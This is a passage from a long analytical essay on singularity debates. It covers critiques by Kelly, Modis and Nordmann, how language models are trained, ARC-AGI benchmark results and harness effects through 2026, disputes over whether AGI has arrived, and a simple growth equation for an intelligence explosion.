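All three see almost the same picture. On each chart, the curve reaches a tenth of the full height a little over three days before the end, so the first person sees a knee at about day 7, the second at about day 17 and the third at about day 27. Day 7 is on the flat part of the second person's chart. Nothing unusual happened on any of those days. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same height, the curve becomes a straight line.

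Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but argued that its effects differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network again doubled three times, from 10 million computers to 80 million, which changed how a large part of the world worked.

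This is a good answer, but it makes the knee a fact about society rather than about the curve. The internet became important once enough people had joined for shops, newspapers and relatives to be worth reaching online, and nobody could have worked out that number from the growth rate. Similarly, someone would have to say what level of AI ability would transform the world, and why, before they could use the curve to predict a date.

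### Kelly's objection to the chart

Kurzweil was answering Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006), which attacked one of Kurzweil's best-known charts. The chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events in biology and technology, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall roughly on a straight line.

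A logarithmic axis never reaches zero. The distance from 1,000 years ago to 100 years ago is the same as from 100 to 10, or from 10 to 1, so anyone can extend the line towards the present indefinitely. Kurzweil had stopped about thirty years short of the present. Kevin Drum, a blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, continued the line and found that the singularity was already happening. If each great event comes halfway between the previous one and today, an event a year ago must have been followed by others six months ago, three months ago and so on, with infinitely many before today.

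Kelly argued that the singularity would have seemed to be arriving whenever someone drew the chart. If Benjamin Franklin (who in fact died in 1790) had mapped it in 1800, he would have found the singularity arriving that year. Kelly concluded that the singularity is always near and therefore meaningless.

Kelly was right that the chart ends on the day someone draws it, but he went too far in assuming that Franklin's line would have been straight. If Franklin had used only the events before 1800 on Kurzweil's list, the most recent gaps between events would still have been many years long, and his line would have flattened out near his own time. To straighten it, he would have had to add recent events that seemed momentous to him, such as the lightning rod or the steam engine. People do tend to add recent events in this way. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that charts like Kurzweil's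 may show how people remember history, with recent events in fine detail and distant ones in outline, rather than how fast history moves. His objection is stronger than Kelly's because it also explains why the line is straight.

Kelly also treated exponential growth as a straight line on this kind of chart. Kurzweil corrected him, explaining that an exponential is straight when only the quantity has a logarithmic scale and time has an ordinary one. A forecaster may extend the line only on that kind of chart, he said, and only if some technology can sustain the growth. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and said that the chart showed only past acceleration. The correction is sound, but it also means that Kurzweil's most famous chart is not evidence for a singularity in 2045.

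### An event horizon instead of an infinity

In the same reply, Kurzweil said that discussions of infinity were beside the point. He meant the word to suggest the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which light cannot escape. Outsiders can still reason about what lies inside, and he thought people could likewise make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, although the size of the change would make this difficult. He agreed with Kelly that the singularity is "not a discrete event".

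The comparison fits the name badly, because in physics the singularity is at the centre of a black hole and the horizon surrounds it. It also suggests too much precision. Astronomers can calculate that the horizon of a black hole with the mass of the Sun is about three kilometres from its centre, but nobody has a formula for the year when the future becomes hard to predict. That year presumably comes earlier for some subjects than for others.

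Kelly thought that people would not notice the change while it was happening. He imagined a caveman by a fire announcing to his baffled companions that they were all talking. Language transformed human life, but each speaker experienced only a small change in communication. This makes the singularity harder to recognise, though not impossible. Few people living in 1780 could have named the Industrial Revolution, but historians can recognise it by comparing the economy before and after. A defender of the singularity could allow for a similar comparison by saying beforehand which measurements should differ.

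### Modis and the S-curve

Modis thought Kurzweil had mistaken the beginning of one kind of curve for another. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he recalled that he had once believed he had discovered the subject first, and had then found a growing "cult" around it, from which he kept his distance.

His alternative was the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Biologists use it for rabbits in a fenced field. When there are few rabbits, their numbers multiply freely. As they run out of grass, growth slows, and the population settles near a ceiling. If M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness, the size of the population at time t is

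X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, this formula gives almost the same numbers as an exponential. If the population is at a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is too high by p/(1 − p). At 1 percent of the ceiling, the error is about 1 percent and easy to miss. At 13 percent it is 15 percent, which Modis thought most people would notice, and at the midpoint the exponential is twice the real population. *Technological forecasting*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

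Modis then tried to calculate how much growth was left. He argued that nothing can seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, just as a seedling can be eaten by rabbits until it reaches a tenth of the tree's full height. A technology that already matters must be past that stage. An exponential curve fitted cumulative American oil production well from 1859 to 1951. Modis placed the curve's "knee" in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, and found that cumulative production was then at 7 percent of its ceiling. World population was at 8 percent of its ceiling in 1850. From cases like these, he concluded that a trend at its knee will grow by a factor of only about 7 to 14, too little to bring about a singularity.

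His own figures for computer chips contradict this rule. Personal computers were already changing office work by 1989, when Intel's newest processor had 1.2 million transistors. The Intel chip that Modis expected in 2012 had about 3.1 billion, more than 2,500 times as many. Under the seedling rule, computing should have been nearly full grown in 1989, because it had already begun to matter.

Modis also expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip for AI, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many as the Intel chip, although it is a larger chip of a different type. He expected internet use outside the United States and Europe to rise from 18 percent of people to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, with further growth only much later. By 2023 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.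 An S-curve looks like an exponential at first, as he said, so it is hard to tell at that stage how high the ceiling is.

Kurzweil accepted that every exponential trend eventually levels off. According to Modis, he argued that the main trends would do so only after the singularity, and that when one technology reaches its ceiling, another takes over. In *There will be no singularity* (2011), Modis answered that new S-curves do follow old ones, but with a period of slow growth in between. He also thought that the whole series forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. This is a reasonable objection to using a smooth trend to predict a date, but it doesn't establish how long the periods of slow growth last.

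Physics does set some limit on growth. Szabo and Sandberg both noted that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that people can reach grows only with the cube of time, and exponential growth must eventually run short of matter. But the limit may be extremely high. One of Szabo's readers cited the physicist Seth Lloyd, who had calculated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is at least a hundred doublings beyond the laptops of 2011.

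In a later article, Modis compared both curves from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* with twenty more years of history. The exponential had predicted great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His slower S-curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and biology. That is only four years after Kurzweil's date for human-level machines. The result of the test depends on what counts as a milestone, a weakness Modis's method shares with Kurzweil's chart. Someone who counts the advances in neural networks from 2012 onwards would score the test differently.

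### Nordmann's grandmother

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, argued that technological change had not recently accelerated, so there was no acceleration to extrapolate. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with his grandmother's. Between her birth in the 1880s and her death in the 1960s, she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the rise of information technology and the contraceptive pill, but otherwise much less that changed how people live.

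A reader who began with the same impression tried to list what had changed since 1957 and produced a very long list, from pacemakers and container shipping to mobile phones. The exchange shows how hard it is to compare lifetimes by counting inventions. Nordmann's figure for child mortality is better evidence because someone measured it, and it suggests that life changed faster for his grandmother in at least one important respect.

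Nordmann also mocked forecasters who extended a trend without asking what produced it. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts said that if this improvement continued, such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Two measurements can support very different forecasts. A straight line through these two gives about 22 letters a minute in 2020, and an exponential curve gives roughly 179,000. Ordinary speech falls between them, at several hundred.

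Nordmann thought the real obstacle was the concentration needed to send each bit, and that engineers could not remove it without knowing far more about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation. The teams relied largely on neural networks trained on recorded brain signals. The enthusiasts' date was too early, but Nordmann also overestimated how much theory engineers would need.

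He attributed the idea's popularity to experts being sceptical about their own fields but trusting about other people's. A neuroscientist who would never promise a working model of the brain may believe that chip designers will deliver one, while the chip designers expect it from neuroscientists. Large projects that need money from many disciplines encourage this. He offered no evidence of how common this pattern is, but it is a plausible reason to look for a forecast's weakest assumption outside the forecaster's own field.

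The reader who made the long list also argued that accelerating technology would only be supporting evidence for the singularity, and that Nordmann had barely discussed the main question, whether people could build a self-improving AI. The reader is right about Good's version of the singularity, but Nordmann's essay is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's version, which depends on accelerating technology.

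### The comparison with religion

Grady Booch, a software engineer who helped create a standard notation for program designs, later told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the idea was too imprecise and too full of "emotional and historic baggage" for rational discussion. Much of that baggage is religious. Kelly compared the singularity with the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to lift believers into heaven without their dying. Both are expected "in the near future", and in Kurzweil's version of the singularity, people who live long enough to reach it receive repaired or replaceable bodies and never have to die.

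Vinge (2010) responded to the familiar phrase "Rapture of the Nerds" by pointing out that different routes to superhuman intelligence resemble different religions. If tiny networked computers spread through every object until the surroundings seemed to think, the obvious comparison would be with animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things, rather than the apocalypse. He found religious analogies "in all directions" because technology had begun to deal with the deepest questions about the mind. He also mentioned Kurzweil's "good-natured" answer, a picture in *The Singularity Is Near*.

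Vinge's reply weakens the comparison without removing it. Kurzweil's promise of immortality resembles older promises, and the resemblance may partly explain its appeal. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so he has an obvious motive to hope for an early date. Readers have good reason to check his dates with particular care, and to give little weight to how many believers share his hope or how confident they are.

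But why someone believes a claim is separate from whether it is true. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells the year before. Tracing his excitement to the novel would not have shown whether a splitting atom releases enough neutrons to split others. Physicists had to count the neutrons to find that out. Similarly, a critic who wants to refute Chalmers has to show that one of his premises is false, and the resemblance to the Rapture is not evidence against any of them. The comparison also fits Good's version poorly, since his argument does not predict eternal life for anyone and leaves open whether the machine will obey.

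### The defenders' own complaints

Defenders of the intelligence explosion were often as irritated by the word "singularity" as their critics. In a 2007 essay for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people mashed three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". He attributed a modest core claim and a strong claim to each school.

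- Accelerating change. The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let people predict when new technologies will arrive.
- Event horizon. The core claim is that minds superior to ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future will then be absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict such a mind would have to be at least as intelligent.
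- Intelligence explosion. The core claim is that more intelligent minds can make themselves more intelligent still. The strong claim is that this quickly produces superintelligence, as progress speeds up from the pace of neurons to that of transistors.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast for the year 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, under which nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which chips would by then improve much faster than Moore's law.

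Yudkowsky disliked a fourth meaning even more, the idea picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article that some "crazy nerds" expect an unspecified huge event. Many who criticised the singularity as a religion were criticising this version. He also rejected definitions that identify a moment without explaining why it matters, such as the point when technology develops fastest.

Two years later, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine meanings of "singularity". Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the idea seriously and wanted to save it from what he called an "unfortunately large number of meanings".

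| Meaning | Claim | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools help people develop the next tools faster | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | Someone creates a mind more intelligent than people | The Singularity Institute |
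| Prediction horizon | People cannot predict what happens afterwards | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings instability and then a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Modis |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Few people, if any |

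Some of these senses are close to opposites. In Kurzweil's sense, change keeps getting faster at the singularity, while in the inflexion-point sense it begins to slow down. The table also lists Modis as a proponent of a singularity, although he insists that there will not be one.

Sandberg also described a kind of growth that would fit the mathematical meaning of "singularity". Suppose that knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X raised to some power φ. If φ is 1, the growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. With φ = 2 and suitable units, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Infinitely many doublings fit into one year, and the formula gives infinity at the end of that year.

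Nothing real becomes infinite, so the assumptions behind a curve of this type must fail before the date when it reaches infinity. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to fall behind the curve in the 1970s. The curve had correctly implied that the trend could not last, though not how it would end. The word "singularity" would have had an exact meaning if writers had used it only for such cases, but it would have excluded Kurzweil's exponential.

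In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Nick Bostrom separated the claims that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will appear, and that nobody can predict what follows. He asked whether, if the first two came true but people could still predict a good deal, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. He called the question purely verbal but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he dropped the term, writing that people had used it confusedly in many senses and that it had acquired techno-utopian associations with no bearing on his argument. He kept "intelligence explosion" and spent much of the book on how one might happen.

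The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. It had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought its annual conference, so the change is weaker evidence of dissatisfaction with the concept of a singularity than it may appear. Still, Muehlhauser and Salamon, who worked at the institute, had defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2012 without relying on Moore's law or exponential trends.

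### The explosion claim without the word

These defenders could drop the word because their argument never needed it. It does not appear in Good's four steps, and replacing it with "intelligence explosion" throughout Chalmers's paper would not change a premise. Kurzweil would lose more by dropping it. He dated the singularity to 2045 but agreed that it was not a discrete event, so he needed to explain what people would observe in 2045 that they would not observe in 2044. If the answer is a certain amount of computing power, he could forecast that amount directly, and the word adds only drama. Vinge could also state his claims without the word, as he did in 1998.

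The word's vagueness also made the evidence harder to judge. When a single term covers both cheaper computers and self-improving machines, a chart of chip prices seems to support Good's loop and Nordmann's doubts about technological progress seem to refute it, though neither has much to do with whether an AI can design a better AI.

Some of the same critics also raised objections that apply to the explosion under any name. Szabo argued that the modern economy rewards specialists, so narrow programs would always beat a general intelligence in the market. He also thought machine learning could advance only as fast as people could build accurate simulations for programs to learn in. Large language models sell well because one system can do many jobs, and they learned mainly from text. Their rise counts against both arguments.

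Kelly pointed out that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot make a mind more intelligent than its own. He distinguished minds that cannot reproduce their own intelligence, minds that can copy it but not substantially improve on it, and minds that can build a more intelligent mind that can in turn build a better one. Good's loop requires people to be in the last group, which Kelly noted was only an assumption. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack the hands and brains for technology, whereas people were already scanning parts of their own brains and simulating how they work. That is a reason to think people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, but it does not show that the machine could build a better one, which Chalmers had tried to address with the proportionality thesis.

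## Whether general AI needed a theory of intelligence first

Allen and Greaves expected general AI to take a long time, largely because they thought people would have to understand the mind before they could build its equal. Within days of their essay, Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate a brain without understanding it, an argument he also used against Linden.

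Cannon noted that the resolution of brain scanners was improving exponentially. He argued that if the trend continued, people could simulate human brains this century, unless experts had underestimated the brain's complexity by many orders of magnitude. He also assumed that thinking depends on patterns in the brain and not on what the brain is made of. On that assumption, a sufficiently detailed copy would think, even if its makers could explain its thoughts no better than their own.

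Allen and Greaves had warned that a scan would miss how the parts of a brain behave. Cannon agreed that a good model needs this information, but saw no reason why scanners should improve only in spatial detail, and cited functional magnetic resonance imaging as an advancing technique. This was a weak example because such scanners track changes in blood flow that take seconds, in regions that usually contain many thousands of neurons, while a single neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

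Brain scanning has not produced general AI, but Cannon's main claim, that people can build a capable mind without a theory of how it works, doesn't depend on scanning. The best evidence for that claim comes from large language models, which he did not discuss.

### How engineers train a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Engineers first train it to predict text that people have written:

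1. They collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A person reading day and night would need more than 80,000 years to get through that much.
2. They set up a neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless.
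3. The network receives a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the passage is "The tightrope walker has excellent" and the next word is "balance". If the network gave "balance" a probability of p, its error L is −ln p. A probability of 10 percent gives an error of 2.30, and a probability of 50 percent gives 0.69.
4. The training program uses calculus to work out how a small change in each parameter w would affect the error. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, so the new value is w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.
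5. The program repeats this across the whole collection of text.

The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. Engineers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. Suppose it tries a math problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.25. In one common method, the training program makes the steps in the two right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (1 − 0.25), and the steps in the six wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. When no program can check the answer, people or other models judge which attempts are better.

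Allen and Greaves had illustrated how brittle AI was with the inference that tightrope walkers need good balance. By the early 2020s, language models could make that inference without anyone telling them the conclusion. Their designers needed a network that could learn many kinds of patterns, a measure of error, a lot of text and enough computing power, but they did not need to know how a child makes the inference. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go in a similar way, from wins and losses.

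The designers of language models did need ideas about how to build them. Artificial neural networks go back to a simplified model of brain cells from 1943, and most language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The first of these partly supports Kurzweil, who hoped for methods inspired by biology. But neither is a theory of how people reason, and researchers still cannot fully explain how a trained model reaches its answers.

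This history also complicates Pinker's remark that processing power is not pixie dust. He was right that a faster computer would not teach a chess program French. With a learning method, however, engineers can use extra computing power to train a larger network on more text, and the network may learn French from that text.

### Building from scratch or copying

Allen and Greaves thought the software for general AI might come from understanding the brain, copying it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Language models fit best in the last category, because developers build them without scanning a brain or waiting for neuroscientists to explain how it works.

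The fit is imperfect, though, because the makers of language models also copy something. Their models learn from trillions of words that record the results of human thinking, so the makers are copying what people have written rather than the brain. This may be why the method worked before either neuroscience or brain scanning was ready. It also leaves room to doubt how far the method can go where people have written little down.

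Training also changes where the complexity brake applies. Allen and Greaves thought the brake would slow AI research as well as brain science. A trained model is complicated, but the training program sets its billions of parameters, and engineers can improve the model without examining them. Researchers who want to explain what those parameters do still face something much like the brake. Allen and Greaves could reply that trial and error will eventually stall without such explanations. That could still happen, but it had not by late 2026.

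### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

A model trained on a large amount of text may answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training data. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make memory less useful. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that the largest shape turns red.

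The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who attempted the original version's private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each task, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Every task is therefore solvable by humans, although a typical person might not solve them all.

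In May 2025 the best AI models solved about 3 percent of ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in that year's contest reached 24 percent, under strict limits on computing power. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 95.0 percent for its new flagship model. OpenAI ran its models itself and reported the best result at any setting, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test. But the same table lists 90.4 percent for its rival Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a score OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate.

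ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games. Players receive no instructions, so they must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March. The best model at the time scored 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of the foundation's technical paper. Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 percent for OpenAI's new model and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's.

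Semafor reported in April that Chollet would regard any rapid rise in these scores as real progress towards general AI (*AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). His statement is useful because he made it before the rise came.

Some of the rise had to do with the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can remember between steps. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low scores of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol to the official harness. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

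On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both approaches. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets them keep only the notes they write. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's maker designed.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
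| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort with the Provider Adapter, but its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness. Only the Standard scores are suitable for comparison with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent.

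The Provider Adapter may give a fairer comparison with people, who remember earlier moves in a game without writing notes. But ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and a system that needs specially designed memory features has not yet met that standard.

The foundation had also tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. It had expected AI systems to need many more, even in games they could finish, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. This result counts against the view that machines can match people only by trying far more possibilities. The comparison does not cover training, during which a model takes in far more material than any person does.

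### The dispute over whether current systems are general

After Astra's release, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] has arrived". Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* noted that Huang sells the chips such systems run on. It contrasted his claim with the view of Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who speaks of "jagged AGI" because current systems are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others.

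ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what AI can do but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most paid work. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general AI, so this standard predates Astra passing the test. TNW quoted Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

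OpenAI's results are uneven in the way Mollick describes. Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 40.9 percent on the company's own data-science tasks. Some of this difference may reflect how hard the tests are, and the table gives no human scores for comparison. AI systems can also work alone for much longer than they could a year earlier, but longer tasks are not necessarily more varied.

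OpenAI's own definition of general AI requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In late October 2026, the news site EconoTimes noted in an article about Astra's two scores that OpenAI had not published a score for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of realistic work from many occupations. It was therefore still unclear whether Astra met OpenAI's definition, even with near-perfect scores on the games.

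Shortly before Astra's release, Gary Marcus argued against calling existing systems general. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he returned to ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. By his count, current AI could do no more than two of them. He also cited companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and were now rehiring.

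Marcus expects general AI to be as good as the best human, so the list includes writing Pulitzer-level books and making Nobel-level discoveries. Hardly any human could pass, so a machine could fail most of these tasks and still match an average person, which is all that Chalmers's first premise requires. The rehiring is better evidence about ordinary work, although it could also reflect the cost of AI or a change in the economy. Marcus did not rule out superintelligence, but thought it probably would not come this decade.

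Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that a system trained mainly on text will not learn how the physical world behaves. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop systems that learn from video and other sensory data. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that he still did not expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence. Astra's ability to work out the rules of unfamiliar games weakens his case somewhat, but games on a small grid are much simpler than a kitchen or a building site.

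LeCun's doubts support Allen and Greaves less than they may appear to, because he also wants to train neural networks, only on different data and with a different design. If his approach succeeds, engineers will again have built an intelligent system without first having a detailed scientific account of human thought.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), cared deeply about the difference between building a mind and understanding one. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes his reaction to Deep Blue: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Nobody had learned from the machine how Kasparov saw a chessboard, and Hofstadter regarded AI that gave no insight into human thinking as a diversion.

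Hofstadter also overestimated what chess would require. In his 1979 book he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. A psychologist who was a strong player had persuaded him that experts rely on recognising patterns, which the programs of the time could not do. He may have been right about how people play, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, so a machine did not need to play the same way.

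A music program called EMI troubled Douglas Hofstadter more. He had an audience at the Eastman School of Music listen to two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by the program, and many of the teachers there took the program's piece for the real Chopin. In 2014 he told Google engineers that he was "terrified", according to a passage from Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book that readers quoted in the comments on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He strongly doubted the singularity's premise at that time, but also thought that Kurzweil might be right and that people might not notice until it was too late.

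Hofstadter remained critical in public. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3, he called the achievements of neural networks astonishing but denied that the networks were conscious. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes part of a podcast interview that appeared in June 2023. In it, Hofstadter said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Now part of him thought they would overtake people in 5 years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He said his core beliefs were collapsing and that he hated the conclusion.

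He was especially surprised that signals in these networks travel in only one direction, because he had believed that deep thinking needed loops. Readers of the transcript pointed out that there is a loop, since each word a model produces becomes part of its input for the next. That explains part of what surprised him, but an expert who had thought about minds for sixty years had still misjudged which machines could do this kind of work.

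Hofstadter's change of mind is weak evidence about when general AI will arrive, since he is only one person and his own range of dates shows how unsure he was. It is better evidence against his earlier forecast, because he had no commercial reason to change it and plainly did not want to. The new systems did not refute his complaint that a machine can succeed without explaining the mind. If anything, they were further examples of it, but he had been wrong to expect that such machines would take centuries.

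He also began to suspect that the human mind was less complex than he had imagined. This does not follow from what language models can do, because a model may produce a good paragraph in a very different way from a person. Similarly, Deep Blue did not show that Kasparov's brain worked by searching millions of positions a second.

### What the critics got right

As the critics said, the defenders had not described a method for building general AI. Chalmers, Kurzweil and Cannon did not propose training a network to predict text and then rewarding it for completing tasks, so the later success of that method does not fill the gap in their arguments.

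The critics had much weaker grounds for inferring that a method was far away. The transformer appeared only six years after Allen and Greaves wrote their essay. One important part of the method, the basic procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, had been widely known since 1986, yet critics were saying that nobody knew where to start. They could not easily have recognized the procedure's importance, because it had also produced many disappointments. That difficulty supports Yudkowsky's reply to Aaronson that not knowing how to solve a problem is little evidence of how long the solution will take.

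Allen and Greaves's premise could still be partly true. If the systems of 2026 fall short of general AI, nobody has yet shown that training alone can produce it. Companies may overcome the remaining weaknesses with more training of the same kind, and general AI would then not have needed a theory of intelligence. If those weaknesses instead persist for decades, until someone discovers how people avoid them, Allen and Greaves will have been right that the last part of the work required understanding, though they will still have greatly underestimated what engineers could achieve without it.

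Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is also still open, but the whole-brain models he expected to supply the software were not built by the time he predicted.

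## Whether each gain in AI makes the next one easier

General AI alone would not produce an intelligence explosion. Each improvement would also have to bring the next one sooner, which Chalmers assumed in his proportionality thesis and Yudkowsky treated as an open question about returns on reinvestment. A short equation, the same one Sandberg used for the growth of knowledge, makes the condition exact:

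dA/dt = c·A^r

Here A is the ability of AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and c sets the initial pace. The returns exponent, r, measures how strongly present ability contributes to further progress.

Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 1 a year. With r = 0.5, A = (1 + t/2)², which reaches 4 after two years. With r = 1, A grows exponentially as eᵗ and reaches about 7.4 after two years. With r = 1.5, A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which goes to infinity as t approaches two years.

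| r | A after two years | Length of the first three doublings | Work each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 9.9, 14.1 and 19.9 months | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | 7.4 | 8.3 months each | Twice as much |
| 1.5 | Infinite | 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 months | 1.4 times as much |

The last column assumes that an AI twice as able does twice as much research in a month. On that assumption, an explosion can happen even if research gets harder. With r = 1.5, each doubling of ability takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before, but the AI doing the work is twice as productive, so it finishes sooner. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

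### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats ability as a single number and r as a constant, though r is not expected to stay above 1 forever. A passage quoted in *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes a "software singularity", in which doublings speed up, from a "software fizzle", in which they slow down. Even the singularity eventually becomes a fizzle, because returns get worse before ability reaches infinity.

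The equation also omits computers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a separate feedback loop through chip production. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and the profits would pay for more chips. This slower loop could continue even if gains from better software alone ran out.

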